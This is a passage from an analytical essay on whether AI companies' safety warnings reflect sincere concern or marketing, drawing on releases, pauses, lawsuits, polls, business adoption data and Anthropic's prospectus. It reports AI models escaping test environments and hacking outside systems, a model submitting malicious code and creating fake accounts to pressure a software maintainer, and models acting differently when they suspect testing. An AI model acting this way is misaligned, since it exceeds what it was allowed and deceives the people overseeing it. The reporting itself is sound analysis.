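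Parental controls avoid this problem because parents can see the settings and feel reassured, while the teenagers who lose features have less say over which products the family allows. Companies therefore have a reason to favour safeguards for children over equally useful ones that adults would complain about, even though some of the people in the lawsuits were adults.

Courts can give a company credit for safeguards that customers never see. Lawyers can demand internal test results and emails, which give the company evidence for its defence if it did the safety work. If it skipped that work, it may have to explain why.

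## When safety warnings are read as marketing

When an AI company warns that its own technology is dangerous, some critics call the warning an advertisement, because a model that can do serious harm must also be very capable. Others think such warnings frighten the public and damage the company. Both could be right about different audiences, since an investor may care mostly about how powerful a model is, while a parent cares mostly about the danger. A warning that drives customers away is better evidence of sincerity than one that attracts investment, which a company would have reason to give even if it didn't believe it.

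### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model so far, but gave access only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. WaveSpeed also quotes Anthropic as saying that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", though it wanted users eventually to be able to deploy equally capable models safely.

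Anthropic's main evidence was that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that the model might also find five flaws in one program and chain them into a single attack. On a standard test of fixing real software problems, Mythos scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for the earlier Opus 4.6.

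Outsiders couldn't check most of the vulnerability claims at the time. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, so Anthropic had good reason to withhold its best evidence. But a boastful company would also have announced a large number of flaws and given few details.

Some independent commentators thought the restriction was justified. Willison (2026) titled his piece *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Platformer's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, acknowledged that ominous announcements from AI companies can look like "a strange new form of marketing hype" and asked outside experts for their views. Alex Stamos, of the security firm Corridor, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". He thought defenders had only about six months before models that anyone can download caught up.

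The announcement also got a lot of attention. CNBC reported that the Federal Reserve chairman and the Treasury secretary had called bank CEOs to an emergency meeting about the model.

Sceptics recalled GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 because people might use it to produce disinformation and spam. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes Anthropic's approach as borrowed from OpenAI's early years, though it grants that the caution may be justified. Joseph Crawford made a similar comparison on a personal blog. He argued that Anthropic's safety message couldn't be separated from the marketing value of sounding uniquely powerful, though he didn't think the underlying work was fake.

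Crawford is right about that, but the comparison with GPT-2 has a weakness. Nobody could test in advance OpenAI's prediction of how people might misuse fake text, while a software's owner can check whether a vulnerability exists.

The restriction cost Anthropic whatever it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone. But some of the partners were valuable customers to impress, and a company without enough computing power to serve the public would have lost little by waiting. The restricted release is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms.

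### What later models could do

Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claim that AI models had become capable of dangerous hacking. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5, a newer version of Anthropic's model, submitted malicious code to a real software project.

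On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger to sell a model, though they don't confirm the number of vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found, because none of them involved that model.

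By September, Anthropic was selling a model of this kind to the public. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* says that Claude Fable 5.1, generally available since September 1, is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 but declines high-risk cybersecurity requests or passes them to a different model. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it could do so safely, and it still gave the less restricted version only to vetted organisations. Both facts count against the cynical view that the danger lasted only until Anthropic had a product ready.

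### Why a company might want to sound dangerous

The suspicion that safety warnings serve as marketing predates Mythos. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways talk of human extinction could benefit AI companies. Such talk could make their products seem sophisticated, encourage investment, and give executives more influence over regulation. It could also let companies call for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell, and draw attention away from problems such as copyright and surveillance.

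These benefits are plausible, but a company can benefit from a warning it also believes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the warnings cause the hype and investment. It also points out that companies in profitable markets commonly try to shape regulation, with or without talk of extinction, and that a wider range of possible risks strengthens the case for regulating now.

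One way to tell belief from promotion is to look at warnings from people who don't gain from them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He said that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and that his warning wasn't a "marketing stunt".

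A researcher who quits has much less reason than a company to exaggerate what its products can do, though he may want attention. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that Coxon was correct and said the company had no plan yet. Admitting that seems unlikely to help sell Claude.

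The business press found the situation absurd. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed mock risk factors for Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offerings, including "We do not know how our products work. Don't ask us."

### The calls to slow down

Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies needed to slow AI development. In June, he had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. The September essay went further, warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months.

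Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that rival AI leaders quickly backed the essay. Elon Musk endorsed it within an hour, and Sam Altman did so an hour and a half later. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that evening that its direction was correct. Altman also announced that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

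Musk and Altman both wrote that Amodei was right, which they would have had little reason to do if his warning had mainly promoted Claude. This makes the simplest version of the advertising explanation less convincing. But the whole industry could benefit from seeming powerful, and Berkowitz suggests another shared motive. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' best chance of avoiding stricter rules than they wanted.

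On September 29, the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. They repeated their calls for regulation on November 30. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Endorsing a proposal commits a company to little, and VandeHei and Allen note that there were still no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

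OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

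OpenAI's eleven-day pause in training its best models in September must have delayed its work and cost it money. But almost any company would stop to find out how a model had reached the internet, if only to protect itself. The pause shows that OpenAI took a failure of containment seriously. It is weaker evidence that the company would slow down when nothing had gone wrong, which is closer to what Amodei was proposing. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model, announced in November, was nearer to his proposal.

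### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks large AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. He calls this "regulatory capture", a term that usually means an industry has gained control of its regulator. Sacks uses it to mean that these companies are seeking rules they can afford to follow but startups can't.

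Since at least October 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to influence regulation. That month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature". Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes Sacks's response that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

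Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) questioned whether both sides were being hypocritical. Sacks and other White House advisers came from wealthy technology interests, while Anthropic was raising and spending billions to advance a technology it said it feared.

Sacks has also allowed that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology rather than a desire to shut out competitors, according to a report of his remarks in March by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. He still objected to the "permissioning regime" it wanted, in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips. The concession strengthens his case, because a rule can keep out startups whatever its supporters intend.

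His economic argument is that safety rules impose fixed costs. In an invented example, audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales but twice the revenue of a startup with $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes the related point that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process would require.

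However, the startup would pay nothing if the rules covered only companies that train the most powerful models. Safety advocates are wary of broad exemptions because people can download small models and customise them until few safeguards remain. The strength of Sacks's objection therefore depends on which companies lawmakers exempt.

His accusation also fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. An established company might well want its competitors to pay for audits, but a compulsory wait before using a new model to build the next would mostly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic. Even so, a company that is ahead may not mind a rule that slows everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

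Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both critics object to who would write the rules, whereas Sacks wants fewer rules than Amodei does.

In October, Anthropic gave both kinds of critic more reason for suspicion. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company proposed an AI safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, though it had broadly opposed doing so. The bill also counted an AI incident as catastrophic only if it caused at least 50 deaths. One of Anthropic's senior policy officials later backed away from parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws without rigorous federal ones, and state laws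 in California and elsewhere also define catastrophes partly by deaths.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

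According to Berkowitz, Sacks responded to the September essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, and said a refusal would expose their appeals as "just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a sensible test of sincerity, since slowing down alone hurts a company far more than recommending that everyone do it. OpenAI's eleven-day pause and Anthropic's six-week delay meet it to a small extent.

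But a company could fail Sacks's test and still be sincere. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. He also thinks only a law can make every company comply. A company might refuse to stop alone because it believed both claims, or while only pretending to believe them.

### Do warnings hurt the company that gives them?

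*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, argues that Amodei harms his company by talking so much about safety. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules that kept any hint of danger out of their advertising. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work because each might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security amid hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people.

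Gioino argues that a company presenting itself as the safe one implies that the industry is unsafe. This would be a reputational spillover, in which one company's conduct changes how people see its competitors or the whole industry. Anthropic could gain compared with OpenAI while making people more suspicious of both.

The comparison is less persuasive as advice. Pan Am told passengers they were safe, and the bombing contradicted that. Amodei says AI is dangerous, so an accident would make him look right, even if it also made people angry at him. Airlines could stay silent about danger because governments certified aircraft and investigated crashes. AI has no equivalent system, so if the companies stopped talking about risks, the public would lose one of its few sources of information about those risks.

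In August, Amodei answered his critics in a long post on X. Fortune (2026) reports that he was responding to investor Gavin Baker, who had repeated a second-hand claim that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Amodei denied that his warnings, or those of other chief executives, had caused the public's negative view of AI. He blamed the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, such as curing diseases.

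Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, takes the opposite view and blames "fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts", along with AI's effects on jobs, creativity and the environment.

The trends in public opinion don't settle the argument. Pew's measure of concern rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, but that period included both ChatGPT's release and the 2023 public statement on extinction risk signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. International comparisons slightly favor Amodei's position. People in India and Nigeria trusted ChatGPT far more than Americans did, even though executives' warnings are available everywhere. However, the warnings may have received much less coverage in those two countries.

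Most Americans don't dismiss AI leaders' warnings as marketing. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, in which 26% said AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump. The headline goes beyond these answers, because people can think a disaster is possible without being terrified of it.

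An earlier poll suggests that many people give the danger little weight. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than the 5% or 6% of everyone else who did. The poll ended on June 3, before the summer's hacking incidents, so the numbers may have changed.

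Randomised survey experiments could test whether warnings reduce trust, but the available studies don't test this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured how serious the audience at a Harvard book talk thought the risk was, not how much they trusted AI companies. People who attend such a talk are also an unusual group.

The most relevant evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August. Liberal and conservative men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants hadn't heard of it,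 many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

This suggests that a warning from an executive persuades people less than an example of something going wrong. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and it was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. It measured whether people believed the warning, not whether the warning made them think worse of the speaker.

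Engagious also tested an optimistic message, and participants doubted many of its claims about longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. Promising benefits evidently wasn't enough, which fits Amodei's view that the industry needs to deliver them. But people worried about losing their jobs may stay worried even if AI cures a disease.

To test the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to read Anthropic's warning, the same warning from a university scientist, a report of a medical benefit AI had already delivered, or nothing about AI. They would then ask all participants how much they trusted Anthropic, OpenAI and the industry as a whole. If Gioino is right, Anthropic's warning should reduce trust in the industry more than the scientist's.

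### The penalty for publishing bad news

A company that publishes a bad test result gives journalists a bad headline and may help its rivals. In October, for instance, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about the July test of Claude Mythos 5. Among other things, the model had created fake accounts to pressure the software project's maintainer, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

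The context is harder to fit into a headline. The test gave the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and the institute says no harm resulted. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also reports that newer Claude models attacked less often, but they more often said they were being tested, which may partly explain the decline in attacks. Anthropic deserves some credit for describing the incident bluntly, but it couldn't have kept it quiet, because a government body knew about it.

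A company can also lose trust by disclosing bad news late. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told US officials on October 8 and published a blog post the next evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball", one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. It may have had good reason to check the facts first, but readers could easily suspect that it chose Friday evening because few people would be reading.

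Politicians have also complained about the warnings themselves. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Sanders, by contrast, has used such warnings to argue for regulation. After Coxon resigned, Sanders said that "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity, and he promised a bill to pause AI development.

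On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

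Florida, by contrast, is suing OpenAI for describing ChatGPT as safe. If both kinds of suit succeed, lawyers may advise AI companies to say as little as possible about danger or safety. But a public warning can also help a defendant, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a risk that its chief executive has repeatedly written essays about.

Specialists are more likely than the public to reward disclosure. The AI Safety Index's reviewers and Williams and Freund, for example, gave Anthropic credit for its disclosures. These specialists are few, but some advise governments and large customers.

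Incident counts can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical example, Company A runs 1,000 tests, finds 20 serious failures and publishes them all. Company B runs 50 tests and publishes the two failures it finds. Company C runs no tests, so it has no failures to publish. Company A gets ten times as many bad headlines as Company B, although Company A's model failed in 2% of tests and Company B's failed in 4%.

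People usually don't know which tests a company ran, so they can't infer bad results from its silence. A legal duty to run certain tests and report serious incidents would reduce the penalty for honesty, since a careful company would no longer be the only one disclosing bad news. In October, the Trump administration was developing a process for reporting incidents, and Curi reports that AI companies wanted clearer instructions. The idea may also be popular, since Engagious's participants supported mandatory incident reporting by AI companies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

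## Business customers, investors and staff

Of the three groups, staff have probably done the most to push AI companies towards caution. Business customers seem to choose AI products mostly on coding ability and price, and investors have put huge sums into companies with very different safety grades. All three groups are better placed than the average chatbot user to judge an AI company, so they might reward careful companies more reliably than the public does.

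### What businesses mean by safety

A bank that asks whether a chatbot is safe probably wants to know whether the supplier will keep the bank's data private, whether the service will stay up, whether outsiders can manipulate the chatbot into producing output it shouldn't, and who will pay if it gives a customer bad advice. The bank can write all of this into a contract. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because nearly all the victims would have no connection to the bank.

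These two ideas of safety overlap most for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, who covers Anthropic for the research firm PitchBook, treats rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more access to real systems. He expects the consequences to include lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. A company that wants to sell agents to banks therefore has a commercial reason to stop those agents from breaking into other people's computers.

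The two can also conflict. A supplier that keeps its customers' requests can search them for signs of misuse, but a law firm may refuse to use a model whose maker keeps its documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions data-retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with unpopular models and a strong new one from OpenAI. (Revenue still grew by 45% in three months.)

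### Which AI companies businesses pay

The most useful regular data on business customers come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product in a given month. The table shows the share of businesses that paid each AI company, using the figures Ramp published at the time.

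| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | −16.4 |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

Much of the jump between April and June is probably not real. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%, so it must have been 39.6% the month before. That would mean a rise of more than seven points in one month, right after a fall of 2.9 points. Ramp more likely changed its method or its sample. Anthropic's lead is safer to compare over time, because such a change would affect both companies.

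Ramp describes these as figures for US businesses, but they cover only Ramp's customers. A start-up with one cheap subscription counts as much as a bank that spends millions. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon may not appear as Anthropic's customers.

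OpenAI looks much stronger in other Ramp figures. Digiday reports that in March, 84% of organisations with a generative AI supplier used OpenAI and 56% used Anthropic, up from 29% a year earlier. Among large enterprises, OpenAI's share was 91%. Digiday presented Anthropic's rise as one benefit of refusing the Pentagon's terms, but most of that year came before the dispute.

### Coding and price

Anthropic was already gaining business customers quickly before the dispute. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* shows that Anthropic's share rose by 2.8 percentage points in January, and that only one business in 25 had been paying for its products a year earlier. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic started with engineers and other early adopters and was winning about 70% of head-to-head contests with OpenAI by February. Trump issued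 his order on February 27.

The dispute may still have helped Anthropic. Its share rose by about five points a month between January and April, faster than in January. But Anthropic was also releasing new models and products, and Ramp's records of what businesses pay for don't include their reasons for choosing it.

The spending data give some clues about their reasons. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so most of that money went to people who can judge whether a model writes good code. Customer support teams were second at 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects them to prefer cheaper, faster models.

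Price matters to engineers too. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* points out that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, could do the same tasks for less and that switching was easy. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 around the end of the summer. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

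*Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* summarises three threats that Ramp's economist saw to Anthropic's lead: pricing that encourages heavy use, unreliable service, and the rising cost of processing images. Uber had already spent its whole 2026 AI budget on Claude. The three threats did not include Anthropic's weakening of its pause pledge.

The growth of xAI, which makes Grok, is the clearest sign that many businesses put little weight on safety grades. xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index in July. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, as the merged company calls its AI division, up from 4.1% in September. That was the fastest growth of any AI company in Ramp's index. Kharazian credits a good coding product, a popular agent and plenty of computing power. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images may have put off some businesses, but SpaceXAI's share still grew.

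Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* names cost and trust as things business buyers care about. This is an analyst's judgment, not a survey of buyers, and "trust" could mean privacy or reliability as easily as catastrophic risk. A better test would be to ask purchasing managers to choose between hypothetical suppliers that differ in price, coding scores, privacy terms and independent safety grades. Their choices would show how much more they would pay for a better safety grade.

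### Customers worried by the designation

When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping a safety commitment, it gave businesses a reason to avoid the company. A contractor might admire Anthropic's limits on surveillance and still drop Claude to protect its own government work.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the customers Anthropic lost this way, and the company's evidence in court was mostly about customers who were worried, not ones who had left. In October it was still warning investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. It also said customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every plausible risk, so these warnings aren't evidence that many customers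 had left.

Anthropic clearly gained more of Ramp's customers than it lost. But Ramp's sample probably contains few large defence contractors, which the designation threatened most. Federal contracts are mostly public, so Ramp could compare its customers that have Pentagon contracts with similar ones that don't, before and after February 27. If the designation drove customers away, the contractors' spending on Claude should have fallen relative to the others'.

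### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, before its initial public offering. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

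Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to drop a safety commitment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Unhappy investors can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

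This arrangement protects Anthropic's mission from investors but not from its founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders could keep an expensive commitment if they wanted to, but they would also face little resistance from shareholders if they abandoned it.

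Scholars quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the arrangement leaves the company wide discretion. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". There are few precedents, since the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller and none faces a decision like whether to delay a powerful AI model.

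Investment analysts have mostly asked how much Anthropic's mission might cost. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave the company 8.0 for governance and said the details could lower that score as far as 5.5 or raise it as far as 8.5. Rolfes asked whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asked whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target.

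These questions are fair, but a careful company's answers would sound worse than a careless one's to someone looking only for profit. Investors might still prefer the careful company if they expected its safeguards to prevent an expensive accident. Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, in which case shareholders could lose everything.

Nolan reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus warn investors of threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can disclose a risk in one sentence and write far more about its business prospects.

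The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because listing a risk is easy and may protect a company if shareholders sue later. Anthropic's statements about its own conduct are more informative. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. But the delay Anthropic announced in November suggests that it is willing to slow down alone for a short time.

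Outsiders can't compare this with what OpenAI would tell shareholders, because the company's June IPO filing was confidential. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion. In September, Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026, citing "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The delay could be a real sacrifice, but companies also postpone share sales for financial reasons, and staying private lets OpenAI put off publishing its own list of risks.

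### Why valuations prove little about safety

Anthropic's value rose sharply during a year of alarming news about AI. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in May. In November it went public at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78 and a price that implied a value of about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows.

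Between May and November, models escaped from test environments, a researcher resigned in protest, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Investors may have admired Anthropic's caution, or they may have ignored these events because the company's revenue was growing so fast. The two valuations also aren't fully comparable, since the later one counts shares that Anthropic might issue in future.

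Investors can't have considered safety essential, because SpaceX also found plenty of buyers for its shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. By then SpaceX already owned xAI, and regulators were still investigating X over Grok's images. The scandal didn't keep SpaceX's investors away, but this is poor evidence that they approved of xAI's conduct, since rockets and satellites probably mattered more to them than a chatbot did.

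Daily share prices would normally help to separate these explanations, because a researcher could check whether a company's shares rose or fell more than those of similar companies after a safety announcement. But Anthropic had no public share price until November 19, so this method cannot be used for the Pentagon dispute or the weakened pause pledge. The six-week delay came later, but rumours about encryption were circulating at the same time and could also have affected the price. Mowshowitz used prediction markets as a rough substitute and estimated that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% in response to its third-quarter revenue figures, which were not directly about safety.

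Public distrust could still cost investors money if it leads people to oppose data centres. Rolfes explains that if local opposition delays a data centre, Anthropic may have to limit usage, turn away new customers or buy more expensive computing power elsewhere. Someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby is unlikely to make an exception for the company with the best safety grade, so the industry's bad reputation would hurt careful companies too.

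### What staff know and what they can do

Employees see more of a company's safety work than any outsider. They also have more power than users, because leading researchers are much harder to replace than subscribers. OpenAI's staff showed this power in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave, though they were demanding Altman's return, not stricter safety rules.

A reputation for safety affects who applies to work at a company. Anthropic has long recruited people who worry about advanced AI, and some of them relied on its old promise to pause. Anthropic also seems to retain staff well. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Google DeepMind did almost as well without making safety so central to its image, so other things must matter too. For instance,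 Anthropic's rapidly rising valuation gave employees with shares a reason to stay.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating better ones. The letter was probably easier to sign because it asked for the ability to slow down, a more modest request than a pause, and because it addressed the government instead of the signatories' employers.

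The letter may have influenced Amodei. He called for a slowdown about six weeks later, and his November essay had almost the same title as the letter. But he might have agreed with the signatories all along, or been responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Staff pressure and the chief executive's own views are hard to separate at a company that hires people partly for sharing those views.

Employees gained another kind of leverage when Anthropic decided to sell shares. The State of AI, a website, argued in September that if the company's prospectus described the danger as its own researchers did, critics could use it as damaging official evidence, but if it played the danger down, one of the company's senior safety researchers would be publicly contradicting it. By then, according to Semafor, a colleague of Coxon's had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Anthropic acknowledged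 in the prospectus that concern about existential risk existed "within our organization", which suggests that its lawyers had taken such statements into account.

Owning shares also gives staff a reason to keep quiet, because an employee with most of their savings in Anthropic loses money if a warning hurts the share price. But people who can sell their shares can afford to resign, and are in a much better position than Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement.

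Staff may also come to know less about their own companies, and they can't warn the public about problems they don't know about. Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, "including our safety research". Nolan reports that the company warned that, as a result, it could lose sight of parts of its operations and its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline".

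## Whether reputation rewards real safety commitments

Criticism, lawsuits and pressure from staff have all changed AI companies' conduct since 2023, but mostly when someone with power over a company wanted a specific change that the company could make without giving up much. The table compares nine cases, and its cost column shows what a company gave up to keep a commitment or lost because of a failure.

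| Case | Could outsiders see it? | Could they check it? | Cost to the company | Who reacted | Did the reaction last? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
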